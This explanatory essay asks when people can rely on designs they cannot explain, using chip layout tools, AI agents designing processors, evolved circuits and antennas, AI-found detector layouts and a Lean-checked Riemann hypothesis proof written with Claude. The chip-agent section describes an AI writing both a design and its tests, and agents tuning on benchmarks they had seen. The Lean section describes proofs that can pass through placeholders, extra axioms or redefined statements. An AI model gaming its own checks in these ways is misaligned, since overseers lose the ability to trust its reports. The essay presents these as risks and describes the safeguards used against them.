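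Anyone could detect a wrong quotient by multiplying it by the divisor, but people who understood the division method could also predict errors and avoid them. Tim Coe, an engineer at another company, inferred from a few reported errors how the Pentium must be dividing, and used his model to predict the much larger error in the example above. He and others then wrote software that checked for risky divisors and, when it found one, multiplied both numbers by 15/16 before dividing. This left the quotient unchanged and kept the chip from using the bad entries. They could do this because the divider was a designed part that worked in a way engineers knew how to explain.

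Intel blamed a script that had copied the table into the hardware. Ken Shirriff, an engineer who examined the chip under a microscope in 2024, found 16 missing entries, 11 of them harmless, and suspects that someone had miscalculated the table's boundary. Comparing the intended table with the actual one would have caught a copying error. But if the boundary was miscalculated, both tables would have had the same gap, and only a check against the definition of division would have found it. Intel and its rival AMD later used formal proofs to make this kind of check on their arithmetic circuits.

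### How often chips fail the first time

Most chip bugs never become widely known, because engineers find them in the first chips from the factory and produce a corrected version, called a *respin*. Siemens EDA, which sells chip-design software, and Wilson Research Group survey the industry about respins. In results Siemens EDA announced in September 2026, only 5% of participants working on custom chips said the first version was good enough for production, down from 14.4% in 2024. Siemens' *Part 12* (2023) reports that the figure was about 24% in 2022, after some twenty years at around 30%.

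The long decline is less certain than it looks, because in 2024 the survey stopped recruiting from industry lists and began using a sample provider. Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* warns against treating the figures from before and after as measurements of the same population. The drop from 14.4% to 5% isn't affected by this change, but 5% of the 320 participants on custom chips is about 16 people, and unusually many of the participants work on processors and AI chips. Some first-time failures may also be planned. In Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*, Frank Schirrmeister of the design-software company Synopsys says that some large chipmakers plan for as many as four respins.

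Schirrmeister also reads the 2024 survey as showing that specification changes cause the design errors behind 70% of respins. Arturo Salz, a colleague at Synopsys, blames specification issues for "60-plus percent" in Semiconductor Engineering's *Trouble Ahead For IC Verification*. These percentages may combine design errors with specification problems, which Siemens lists separately. For 2022, it lists design errors as the leading root cause of functional flaws, and changing, incorrect and incomplete specifications as additional problems. In 2026, logic and functional errors were still a major cause of respins, along with firmware, security, power and timing. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* describes how a product can fail when its parts interact under real conditions, even if every block is correct and every formal property holds.

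None of these accounts lists synthesis programs choosing the wrong gates as a cause. Some timing and power faults arise in the layout, but much of the trouble comes from the specification, the code and the interactions between parts. These are largely things that people write and understand, but the checkers for them are not as good as those for the layers that nobody reads.

### Black boxes that design chips

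When Holm made her comparison in 2019, she noted that no black-box algorithm was designing chips, but that soon changed. Google's AlphaChip uses a neural network to decide where to put a chip's large memory blocks. The network places them one at a time, then receives a score based on the estimated length and crowding of the wires. Over many attempts, it learns to get better scores. Google's researchers wrote in *Nature* in 2021 that it produced layouts in under six hours that were at least as good as those of human experts, who needed months. By 2024 Google had used it for three generations of its AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon*.

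Researchers disputed bitterly whether AlphaChip beat older tools. Andrew Kahng's group at the University of California, San Diego, reconstructed the method and reported in 2023 that simulated annealing, a technique from the 1980s, usually did better. Simulated annealing makes random changes, keeping those that improve the layout and, early on, some that make it worse. Igor Markov, another chip-design researcher, argued that the *Nature* paper left out data and details needed to support its claims. Google's researchers replied that Kahng's group had skipped training the network on earlier chips and had used far less computing power. *Nature* put a warning on the paper in 2023, then removed the warning and published an addendum in 2024. Google's chip designs are confidential, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison on the chips that matter most.

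The dispute over AlphaChip is about whether its network finds better layouts than other methods do, and so whether anyone has to use it. If simulated annealing does as well, AlphaChip is no evidence that only a black box could find such layouts. Neither side is worried that AlphaChip would produce a chip that miscalculates, because its layouts go through the same final checks as any others.

In 2026, AI agents took over much of the work above placement. These language models run design tools, read the results and decide what to do next. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) describes an agent that turned a 219-word document into a complete processor layout in 12 hours, with performance similar to that of a cheap Intel chip from 2011. *An AI agent just designed a complete RISC-V CPU from scratch* (Kundu) points out that the processor had run only in simulation, where the company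 checked it against a standard simulator.

*Redwood*, an AI accelerator from Architect Labs, went further in August. According to a summary of *Redwood* (2026), two people wrote the specification, and an AI system produced everything below it in under two weeks, including the RTL, the tests and the formal proofs. The design runs on an FPGA, a chip that users can reconfigure after manufacture. R&D World notes that the advantage claimed for a custom-chip version is a projection.

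OpenAI's Jalapeño, a chip for AI inference, has been manufactured. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) credits AI with helping the team get from initial design to tapeout in nine months. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) put the time to tapeout at about 16 months, counting from when the company began hiring the team. Tom's Hardware reports that AI improved on human baselines by 56% for one kind of multiplier and 10% for a circuit that keeps running totals, but people remained responsible for the architecture.

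Agents bring a risk that synthesis programs don't. In *Redwood*, the same AI system wrote the design and the tests. If such a system misreads the specification, it may build the same mistake into both, and the faulty design will pass the tests. A proof checker won't prevent this, because it will accept a valid proof of the wrong property. Human teams reduce the risk by having different people write the design and the tests, although two people can misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way.

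Tests can also mislead when the solver has seen them. *AI agents design new CPU architecture that's over 4x more efficient* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that people chose 25 test programs for Frostbite, a processor architecture designed by a startup's agents, and let the agents use ten of them for tuning. In simulations before manufacture, Frostbite did 4.59 times as much work per watt as a simple conventional processor. *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* (Downing, 2026) reports that the advantage fell to 3.83 times on the 15 programs the agents had not used. That is still a large lead, but the lower figure is a better guide to how Frostbite would perform on untried programs.

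Companies are responding by checking the agents' work with conventional tools. Siemens runs its agent's decisions through deterministic, physics-based tools before the work moves on, according to *Siemens Upgrades Its AI Agent to Enable Self-Verifying Agentic AI EDA Workflows* (Hertz, 2026). In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), a person set the goals and approved the work while agents wrote and verified the design, using 115 simulations and four runs on a physical board. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how one person, working evenings and weekends for a few weeks, directed a group of agents that took a design to tapeout, with a formal proof of the theorem behind it. It argues that AI alone has not made designs easier to trust, even though it has made them easier to produce.

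The industry as a whole is cautious. In the 2026 survey, 82.8% of participants said they used AI in verification beyond pilot projects, but only 9.0% had integrated it broadly. Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* lists trust or explainability among the main barriers.

### How far the comparison goes

Chips show that people can sensibly rely on something that no single person, or even a whole team, understands. The engineers on a chip project know its specification and code between them, but none of them knows why the software put a particular gate in a particular place. The software chose the placement through a search that nobody followed, and engineers rely on such results every day.

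Engineers can rely on software to search for an arrangement of gates because the search has so little freedom. People have already specified what the gates must compute in readable code, called RTL, and a separate program compares the result with that code. An engineer can usually trace the purpose of a gate in an ordinary processor back to a few lines of RTL. A neural network that looks for tumors in X-rays has no such code to check it against or to explain what one of its numbers is for. The comparison is weaker even for some hardware, such as the wireless chips from a Princeton University project whose layouts their makers could not explain.

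## Devices found by automated search that their makers could not explain

The programs that lay out ordinary chips can use only gates, clocks and wiring rules that engineers already understand. In the 1990s Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, dropped these restrictions to see what an automated search would produce. Since then, engineers and physicists have let programs search almost as freely for designs for antennas, wireless chips and gravitational-wave detectors. Some of the resulting designs worked in a laboratory, in orbit or only in simulation before anyone could explain why.

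### A circuit that told two tones apart

Thompson wanted a circuit that could distinguish a tone of 1,000 cycles per second from one of 10,000. Each tone was a square wave, a voltage that jumps back and forth between high and low. The circuit was supposed to output a steady five volts for one tone and zero for the other. An engineer would normally time the waves with a clock, but Thompson allowed no clock and no components outside the chip. The chip's own components respond within a few billionths of a second, far too fast to time such slow waves in any obvious way. Thompson (1997), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, recalls that many people thought the task was impossible.

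He used an FPGA, a chip with a grid of small cells whose functions and connections a user sets by writing to a memory. Configuring a ten-by-ten corner of the grid took 1,800 bits, so there were 2¹⁸⁰⁰ possible circuits to search, a number with 542 digits.

Thompson searched for a circuit with a genetic algorithm, a program that imitates natural selection. The program started with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits. A computer loaded each string into the real chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone and scored the circuit by how much its average output voltage differed between the two tones. The program then kept the best string and made 49 new ones by combining and slightly altering existing strings, choosing higher-scoring strings more often. Thompson had earlier tried a cruder score, which checked only whether the output counted as high or low. That search failed, and he concluded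 that the score has to reward very small improvements.

The best of the first 50 circuits put out five volts whatever the input. After 220 generations, the best circuit mostly copied its input to its output. By generation 3,500 it was doing the task almost perfectly, and the last spikes in the output disappeared around generation 4,100. The run of 5,000 generations took two to three weeks, and Thompson worked on something else in the meantime.

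To find out which cells mattered, Thompson had a program fix the output of one cell after another at a constant value and keep each change that did no harm. The circuit needed only 32 cells. Some cells had no connected path to the output, yet the circuit worked worse when he fixed their values, and fixing one of them nearly stopped it from working. He suspected that these cells affected their neighbors through the power supply or through electromagnetic fields.

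The circuit worked perfectly over the range of about 10°C that the laboratory's temperature had covered during the search. Thompson then warmed the chip to 43°C with a light bulb and cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the windows on a breezy evening. At both temperatures, the output flickered for one of the tones. When he loaded the circuit into a different part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%, but another hundred generations of search in the new location restored perfect performance. The circuit also did worse on a second chip of the same model.

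By 1999 Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell had worked out much of the explanation. They measured the chip's power consumption, routed internal signals to the outside, simulated the circuit and rebuilt it from separate components. They found that all activity in the circuit stops within 20 billionths of a second of the input going high and doesn't resume until the input drops again, 500 millionths of a second later for the slow tone and 50 millionths for the fast one. Yet within 200 billionths of a second after the drop, the output correctly reflects how long the input was high.

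Each time the input drops, one part of the circuit briefly oscillates in a way that depends on how long the input was high. Two other parts convert differences in this oscillation into a steady output, using tiny delays in the signals between the parts. The mysterious cells all lie on or next to the paths of these signals, and changing the delays in simulation had much the same effect as holding the cells fixed.

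Thompson and Layzell could not find where a motionless circuit stores the length of the pulse. They ruled out self-heating and circulating signals too short to measure. Their best guess was that some unintended capacitance in the chip slowly charges or discharges. Neither the simulation nor the rebuilt circuit reproduced the effect. They also went back to the first circuit in the run that had responded to pitch at all. Its logic diagram was identical to that of its immediate ancestor, which had not responded, so the logic alone could not explain the difference.

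Even so, their partial explanation let people predict something important about the circuit's reliability without knowing how its central mechanism worked. Circuits with feedback can behave normally for a long time and then change without warning, which tests lasting a few seconds would miss. But Thompson's entire circuit resets every time the input goes high, so such a delayed failure is very unlikely.

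### An antenna for three small satellites

NASA's Space Technology 5 mission needed antennas for three satellites, each about half a meter across. An antenna had to weigh under 165 grams, fit inside a cylinder 15 centimeters high and wide, and reflect little power back at either of two radio frequencies. It also needed enough *gain* over a wide band of directions. Gain is the strength of an antenna's signal in one direction compared with that of an ideal antenna that radiates equally in all directions.

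*Evolutionary Design of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission* (Lohn, Linden and colleagues, 2003) describes two genetic algorithms that searched for a suitable bent wire. One evolved small programs of commands such as "add a wire of this length" and "turn by this angle". Each program drew one arm of an antenna, and the software added three rotated copies. A standard electromagnetic simulator then calculated the gain and reflections. Simulating the whole satellite would have taken too long, so the engineers modelled it as an infinite flat sheet of metal and later checked the best designs on a surface of the right size.

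The engineers also allowed for imperfect manufacturing. The software scored each design several times, with small random errors in the angles and wire thicknesses, and kept the worst score. Antennas produced this way also tended to work over a wider range of frequencies, which the engineers had not asked for.

The winning antenna looked like a tangle of twigs, and Lohn and colleagues thought expert designers would probably never have produced it. The program that drew it used up to a dozen turns in a row where two would have been enough. In a test chamber at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, a prototype had the required gain. Its reflections were slightly above the limit, which the engineers attributed to the test equipment.

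Then NASA moved the mission to a much lower orbit, where the satellites would also have to transmit straight up. The winning antenna was useless for this, and everyone understood why. The signals from its four identical arms cancel out directly overhead. The engineers switched to a single arm and changed how designs were scored. They also banned branches, which they had found hard to build precisely enough. Within a month they had a new antenna.

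A contractor had meanwhile designed a more conventional antenna, a helix of four wires. Linden, Hornby and colleagues compared the two kinds on a mock-up of the satellite, which carries one antenna on top and one underneath. Two helixes achieved 38% efficiency, a helix and an evolved antenna together achieved 80%, and two evolved antennas achieved 93%. The evolved antenna took about three person-months to design and build, compared with five for the helix. *Computer-Automated Evolution of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission* (Hornby, Lohn and Linden, 2011) reports that both antennas evolved for the original orbit also outperformed the helix.

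The comparison on the mock-up may favor the evolved antennas, because the contractor had shaped the helix's beam for the original orbit. The satellites that NASA launched in March 2006 carried one antenna of each kind. Carlisle and Webb report in *Space Technology 5* that the evolved antennas were used heavily throughout the three-month mission and "performed very well".

Nobody has needed a reason for each bend in the wire. Engineers know the laws that govern the antenna and can calculate its signal in every direction. They understood it well enough to see at once that the new orbit ruled out the first design. They lacked a simple explanation of why this shape works better than another. An explanation would have helped them redesign the antenna by hand, but running the search again took only a few weeks.

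### Wireless chips designed backward

Radio signals on a chip for fast wireless links may oscillate tens of billions of times per second. At such frequencies, the shape of the metal carrying a signal determines how much of the signal passes, reflects or leaks away. Engineers usually begin with a familiar arrangement of parts and adjust its dimensions. In *inverse design*, the engineer instead specifies how signals should behave, and a program searches for a shape that produces that behavior. *Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers* contrasts this with the usual method, which depends on slow sweeps through possible dimensions, improvised optimization or expert experience.

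In December 2024 Emir Ali Karahan, Kaushik Sengupta and colleagues at Princeton University and IIT Madras published a general version of the method in *Nature Communications*. The program divides a patch of the chip into small squares, each with or without metal. Even a grid of 20 by 20 squares allows about 10¹²⁰ shapes. For each shape it tries, the program must determine how signals would travel between the points where the metal connects to the rest of the chip.

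A conventional simulator calculates this by solving Maxwell's equations, the laws of electromagnetism, throughout the structure. That is accurate but too slow to repeat for huge numbers of candidates. The researchers therefore trained a neural network on shapes they had already simulated. The network learned to predict the simulator's results directly from the pattern of squares, in a tiny fraction of the time. A search program can then produce a design in minutes by trying many shapes on the network and sending only the most promising ones to the full simulator.

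The network is itself a black box, but its mistakes do limited harm because the simulator checks its predictions before anyone builds a chip. The simulator should expose the error when the network overrates a bad shape, though the search still misses good shapes that the network underrates. Overrating is probably the more common problem among the finalists, since a search for the highest predicted score tends to pick shapes that the network rates too highly.

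The resulting patterns look more like random blotches than circuit parts, but the researchers manufactured chips with them and measured their performance. A conference paper from Princeton, *IMS Deep Learning Enabled Generalized Synthesis of Multi-Port Electromagnetic Structures and Circuits* (2024), reports a power amplifier with a bandwidth from 23.6 to 37.3 gigahertz, which includes several 5G bands. Another group used a neural network and an evolutionary algorithm to shape part of an amplifier for lower frequencies. In measurements at 2.9 gigahertz, the amplifier delivered about 14 watts and converted 74% of the power it drew into radio output.

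Sengupta said of the Princeton shapes that humans "cannot really understand them". This is partly true but misleading, because the chips involve no physics beyond Maxwell's equations, which are about 160 years old. An engineer can calculate the current at any point in the metal, or work out the effect of removing a square or changing the signal's frequency. People can therefore predict many of the ways a chip could fail.

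People lack a story, in Alex Flint's sense, for each part of the shape. Without one, an engineer who wants a slightly different amplifier can't tell which squares to change and has to run the search again. Engineers also have to work out for themselves which failures to look for, because a simulator tests only what someone thinks to test. Still, Sengupta's remark describes how the shapes look to people now, and a tidier shape might perform just as well.

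Sengupta also warned that the AI can produce elements that don't work, which human designers still have to correct. Such faults matter less here than they would in a self-driving car, because they show up in simulation or on the test bench before the chip goes into a phone. James (2025) presents the method as a complement to human creativity.

### Detectors for gravitational waves

Gravitational waves are ripples in space caused by events such as the collision of two black holes. The LIGO observatories in the United States detect them by sending laser light along two perpendicular arms, each four kilometers long. A passing wave changes the length of an arm by less than the width of a proton, which slightly alters the returning light.

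Mario Krenn, of the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light, and Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari, of the California Institute of Technology, searched for better layouts for gravitational wave detectors. Just ten mirrors and beam splitters can form more than 100 million arrangements. A program can't turn one arrangement into another in small steps, so it can't use gradients directly to search among them. *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (Krenn, Drori and Adhikari, 2023) describes a template that makes gradients usable, a grid of beam splitters with mirrors on all sides. The program can in effect remove a mirror by making it perfectly transparent. It can therefore search for a layout by adjusting numbers that vary smoothly, up to 463 of them for a five-by-five grid.

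Their program, Urania, started from thousands of mostly random settings and improved 1,000 at a time, returning more often to the better ones. It also removed parts that made no difference. A simulator called Finesse calculated each design's sensitivity, with penalties for laser beams strong enough to damage the optics. The search used about 1.5 million processor-hours. Progress came in jumps between long periods of almost no improvement.

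The physicists compared the results with LIGO Voyager, a proposed next-generation detector. They first optimized Voyager's settings for each range of frequencies, so that a new design could outperform it only by having a better layout. Fifty designs outperformed it. On average, the best design for supernovas was 1.6 times as sensitive as Voyager, and the best for the aftermath of neutron-star collisions was 4.1 times as sensitive. A detector 4.1 times as sensitive can detect events 4.1 times as far away. It therefore covers about 69 times the volume of space and should observe about 69 times as many events. All of these gains are simulated, and nobody has built any of the detectors.

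The early designs baffled the people who had asked for them. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work*, Adhikari calls them "not comprehensible by people" and says he would have rejected one as ridiculous if a student had proposed it. One design took months to understand. It sent light around an extra three-kilometer ring before detection, probably to reduce quantum noise by a principle that Russian physicists had identified decades earlier but nobody had tried. Adhikari estimated that LIGO would have been 10 or 15% more sensitive all along if its builders had thought of it.

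Krenn and colleagues explain three designs in detail. LIGO splits the light of one laser between its two arms. The general-purpose design instead feeds light into the arms from their outer ends, using two 36-watt lasers where Voyager uses a single 152-watt laser. It responds to gravitational waves just as LIGO does, but has one fewer thing to control. The supernova design contains mirrors weighing only 10 grams, so light carrying a trace of the signal can push them noticeably. This strengthens the signal about a thousandfold and the noise by much less. Physicists already knew a simpler form of this effect.

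The third design, for neutron-star collisions, was the least intuitive. The physicists deliberately gave up half of its sensitivity to get a layout simple enough to explain. This is a rare measurement of how much performance is lost by insisting on a design people can understand. It supports premise 2 a little, although someone may yet find a simple layout that performs as well as the original.

Most of the collection remains unexplained. When *Physical Review X* published the work in 2025, the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light announced in *AI finds new ways to observe the most extreme events* that many of the tricks were still "completely alien" to the researchers. The physicists have put all 50 designs online for others to study.

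The search also produced designs that scored well but would not be useful. When the program calculated sensitivity at fewer than 100 frequencies, it produced detectors with very narrow peaks of sensitivity exactly at those frequencies. These detectors would miss most real signals. The scores also left out noise from the heat of the mirrors' coatings. After simplifying their three designs, Krenn and colleagues calculated this noise and found it unacceptably high in the designs with very short light paths. They ran the optimization again with a minimum path of five meters instead of ten centimeters. Even then, the general-purpose design would need better coatings to show its full advantage at low frequencies.

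Later work has given people more control over the search. *Co-design of ground-based gravitational wave detector networks* (2026) combines gradients with reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to optimize detectors for scientific goals within limits people set.

### Real tests and simulated ones

Thompson's search used a real chip, while the other three used simulations. This difference largely determined what could go wrong. On a real chip, a search can exploit effects that no model includes, some of them specific to one chip at a certain temperature. In 2002 Layzell and another researcher, Jon Bird, described an attempt to evolve circuits that generate a regular oscillation. One circuit instead acted as a radio, picking up the signal from nearby computers. Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) adds that later analysis often could not explain even the circuits that followed the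 rules.

A simulator contains only physics that somebody wrote into it, so any trick that works in simulation must combine known effects. This is why physicists could hope to decipher Urania's designs. But every simulator leaves something out, and a search will favor designs that benefit from the omission, as with the heat in the detector mirrors.

When these devices failed, it was usually because they depended on something about the test that nobody had meant to matter. This is distribution shift, and automated search makes it worse by picking, from an enormous number of candidates, the ones that best suit the test. The most practical remedy was to vary the test. NASA's engineers added random manufacturing errors, and Krenn's team tested more frequencies. Thompson proposed scoring each circuit on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and voltages. Nobody has to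 understand the device to do this, but someone has to know which conditions to vary, and some, such as a computer on the next bench, are less obvious than temperature.

It was also easier to do without an explanation when a device was easy to test. Krenn's group once used similar software to look for a way of entangling particles of light that had never met. The software proposed an experiment so strange that Krenn was sure it was wrong. A separate mathematical analysis supported it, and in December 2024 a team in China built the experiment and confirmed that it worked. By contrast, the gravitational-wave detector LIGO made its first detection more than 20 years after construction began, so physicists have good reason to want an explanation before they build one of Urania's designs.

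None of the four cases quite shows that people had to use a black box. Thompson's task would have been trivial with a clock, and he admitted that a human genius might match his circuit. NASA had a helix antenna that its managers were willing to fly. The detectors come closest, since thousands of people had spent decades thinking about LIGO without finding these layouts. But a layout that a machine found first may still be explainable, and the physicists who took the time to study three of the layouts could say how they worked.

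## Computer-checked proofs that no one had read

Physicists have to simulate or build a strange new detector before they can trust it, but a computer can check every step of a proof even if nobody understands the argument. In November 2026 mathematicians came to rely on such a check for the most famous open problem in their field, after fifty years of debate about what computers should be allowed to contribute to a proof.

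### Two proofs too long to survey

In 1976 Appel and Haken proved the four-color theorem by considering the smallest map that would need five colors, if any such map existed. They showed that this map must contain at least one configuration from a list of more than 1,000. Their computer then checked, for each configuration, that any five-color map containing it could be reduced to a smaller map that still needs five colors. This contradicts the assumption that the original map was the smallest, so four colors are always enough. The computer checks took about 1,200 hours.

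Thomas Tymoczko objected in 1979 that mathematicians believed the theorem partly because they believed the computer had worked properly, which is the kind of evidence a physicist has for an experimental result. He argued that if the theorem counted as proved, mathematicians had changed what they meant by a proof. He imagined a Martian genius called Simon, whose colleagues check his proofs until they become too long to follow, and then accept his results because "Simon says" so. Tymoczko thought that trusting a computer had the same form as trusting Simon, and that the two could differ only in how good the reasons for trust were.

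Another philosopher, Paul Teller, replied that people survey a proof to find out whether it is one, but that surveying is not part of what makes it a proof. If so, the computer changed how mathematicians check theorems but not what they know. It's also far from clear that human checks are safer. Ulrich Schmidt, a student who went through about 40% of the hand-checked part of the four-color proof, found a significant error, which Appel and Haken later repaired. MadMode's *Formal Verification is catching up with cutting-edge Mathematics* points out that a formal proof followed in 2005, 29 years after the original.

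The Kepler conjecture caused similar trouble for a journal. In 1611 Johannes Kepler proposed that no arrangement of equal balls fills a larger share of space than the way grocers stack oranges, which fills about 74%. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, with about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of programs and data. The *Annals of Mathematics* appointed 12 referees, who reported in 2003 that they were "99%" certain of the proof but could not check all the computer calculations. Hales wanted more certainty, so he and 21 collaborators wrote a formal proof, which they completed in August 2014.

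In both cases, people devised the argument and understood its plan long before a computer confirmed the details, whereas the formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis came before people understood the argument.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers grow. They make up 25% of the numbers up to 100 but only about 7.8% of the numbers up to a million. An old formula estimates how many primes lie below any given number, and its estimate for a million is about 130 too high. The Riemann hypothesis limits this error. At a million the limit is about 550, and it grows only a little faster than the square root of the number.

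Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … extended to every complex number *s* except 1. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which mathematicians call the trivial zeros. The hypothesis is that all the other zeros have real part 1/2. An online database holds more than 103 billion of them, according to *The Riemann Hypothesis and Prime Numbers* (2026), and every one has real part 1/2.

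Few mathematicians doubted the hypothesis, but they rightly didn't count this track record as a proof. The formula for counting primes gives too high a number in every case anyone has calculated, yet J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that it gives too low a number infinitely often. This probably first happens at a number with more than 300 digits.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked on the problem with an internal version of Claude from October 6 to November 16, 2026, according to MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026). He started from a method that Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 on a related problem, counting the solutions of equations in finite number systems. Stepanov constructed a polynomial that had a zero repeated many times at each solution. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if each solution is a zero repeated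 ten times, there can be at most ten solutions.

Repeated zeros are defined with derivatives, and nobody knows how to differentiate a whole number. Alpöge had seen a way around this in a simplified setting, which led him and Claude to consider chains of *theta lifts*, operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. In the announcement, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, Alpöge credits Claude with the crucial suggestion about the chain's length. For a sum over the primes up to X, Claude proposed a chain of √X lifts, or about a thousand for primes up to a million, with each lift standing in for one repetition.

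On November 20 Alpöge released the proof, 17.4 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, with a four-page note instead of an ordinary paper. The proof also covers the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that mathematicians use to study primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. In a footnote, he admitted that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out and that his summary of them "might make zero sense", according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*.

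### How Lean checks a proof

Microsoft developed Lean in the early 2010s to check software, and mathematicians soon adopted it. Lean treats a statement as a type of object and a proof as an object of that type. A proof that every multiple of 4 is even, for example, is a function. It takes a number and evidence that 4 divides it, such as 12 = 4 × 3, and returns evidence that the number is even, such as 12 = 2 × 6. A long proof joins many such functions, using the output of one as the input of the next.

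A small program called the *kernel* checks every step of a proof, from the axioms to the theorem. It examines only the finished proof, so it doesn't matter whether finding that proof took a genius or a month of computing. Nobody therefore has to take Claude's word that a proof is correct, which puts Claude in a better position than Tymoczko's Simon. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* adds that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to be in another.

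A Lean file can compile without proving anything. An author can leave a gap with the placeholder *sorry*, or assume something convenient as a new axiom. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* therefore recommends checking, among other things, that the build includes the file with the main theorem and that the proof uses only Lean's standard axioms.

The method can also be used on software. In *Lean*, de Moura (2026) reports that a general-purpose AI system rewrote zlib, a data-compression library, in Lean and then proved the code correct for every possible input. But someone must first define exactly what "correct" means, which is much easier for data compression than for medicine.

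### Four checks in a day

On November 21 the volunteers who maintain Lean and Mathlib, its main library of formal mathematics, certified Alpöge's proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) takes its four criteria from a blog post published eight days before the proof, so nobody had tailored them to it.

The statement had to be correct, so Alpöge used the definition of the hypothesis that was already in Mathlib, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. Under this definition, which is only a few lines long, the hypothesis is that if the zeta function is zero at *s*, and *s* is neither a trivial zero nor 1, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. The definition excludes 1 because Mathlib assigns the zeta function an artificial value there. The zeta function has no value at 1, but functions in Lean need a value everywhere.

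Only people can judge whether such a definition expresses what Riemann meant. Suppose someone mistakenly restricted the statement to zeros with real part greater than 1. The zeta function has no such zeros, so the statement would be trivially true, and Lean would accept a very short proof of it.

Alpöge's library also had to compile. Dozens of people built it on their own computers and obtained the same raw proof, a file that spells out every step for a checker. This ruled out missing files and any dependence on Alpöge's machine.

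The next step was to check that the library proved Mathlib's statement and not a different one that looked the same. An author could redefine a symbol or give a weaker claim the same name somewhere in the 17 million lines. Yates (2026) notes in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that such loopholes had been a concern with earlier proofs of this kind. The volunteers made a separate file that contained only the statement and relied only on Mathlib, and two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly.

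Finally, the raw proof had to be valid. It passed Lean's own kernel and several checkers written by other people in different programming languages, which made it very unlikely that a bug had let a mistake through. Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, also guard against a flaw in Lean's logic itself, because they come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof, assuming that standard set theory is sound. The volunteers ran all these checks on an exported file that could not execute any code, in case the library contained malicious code.

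Understanding AI concludes that the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers had unnoticed bugs. That is nearly right, but the statement being proved could also contain an error. People had to read a few lines very carefully, but could then skip the other 17 million. The Pythagorean triples proof had likewise depended on a short program that translated the problem into logic.

James Maynard, a number theorist at the University of Oxford, had said he was "98 or 99 percent certain" of the proof while others were still checking it, according to Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* Hales's referees had been about as sure of his. Hales then took 11 years to produce a formal proof, whereas the volunteers took about a day to check Alpöge's, which was already in Lean.

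Without a checker, an unreadable proof can remain in dispute for years. In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki announced a proof of the abc conjecture, an important claim about how addition and multiplication are related. Quanta Magazine's *Why Mathematical Proof Is a Social Compact* (2023) reports that nearly all mathematicians found its more than 500 pages impenetrable. Two mathematicians eventually identified what one called a "serious, unfixable gap", and Mochizuki replied that they had not understood his work. Mochizuki's proof was hundreds of times shorter than Alpöge's and had a human author who said he understood it.

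Mathematicians can also use a certified theorem before they understand why it is true. Neroli (2026), in *On the Fujii conjectures*, assumes the Riemann hypothesis for one Dirichlet L-function to disprove one conjecture from 1988 and prove another. Both conjectures concern the tendency of primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 to outnumber those that leave a remainder of 1. Neroli's argument relies on the hypothesis being true and would work with any proof of it.

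### From 17 million lines to 76,000

In his note, Alpöge also joked that he had decided not to post an ordinary write-up of more than 250,000 pages. Newspapers repeated the figure, and MeteoWeb still presented it as fact in December. On November 23 Alpöge apologized for the confusion and explained that he finds large numbers extremely funny, according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*. He was serious when he said the code was "full of garbage". He had predicted from the start that someone would simplify the argument massively, and probably at once.

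On November 25 Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, published two new versions that prove the same main theorems. Techno-Science's *Hypothèse de Riemann* (2026) reports about 76,000 lines for the compact version and about 300,000 for one meant to be easier to read. These counts exclude comments and blank lines. HeadTopics' *Riemann hypothesis* gives about 113,000 and 477,000 lines with them included. By the lower count, the compact version is about 229 times shorter than the original. If the original figure of 17.4 million includes comments and blank lines, the fairer ratio is 154.

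At ten seconds per line and eight hours a day, a person would need more than 16 years to read the original and less than four weeks to read the compact version. But they might not be able to follow the compact version, because it leaves out steps that a checker can fill in but people need to see. The version meant for readers includes those steps and is about four times as long.

Nobody had to understand the original proof to shorten it, either. Claude could replace part of the proof and run the checkers again, and they would reject any change that broke the argument. The volunteers' checks had already shown that an untidy search can still be reliable. The shorter versions show that little of the original length came from the difficulty of the theorem, so the 17 million lines on November 20 were weak evidence that the reasons for the Riemann hypothesis are too complicated for people.

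### What people could explain by December

Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, began writing a guide to the proof almost immediately, with help from several AI systems. By November 22 the guide had 265 pages but still did not prove 13 assumptions behind a central step, according to Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann*. Rubinstein has since set out the basic argument in 15 steps.

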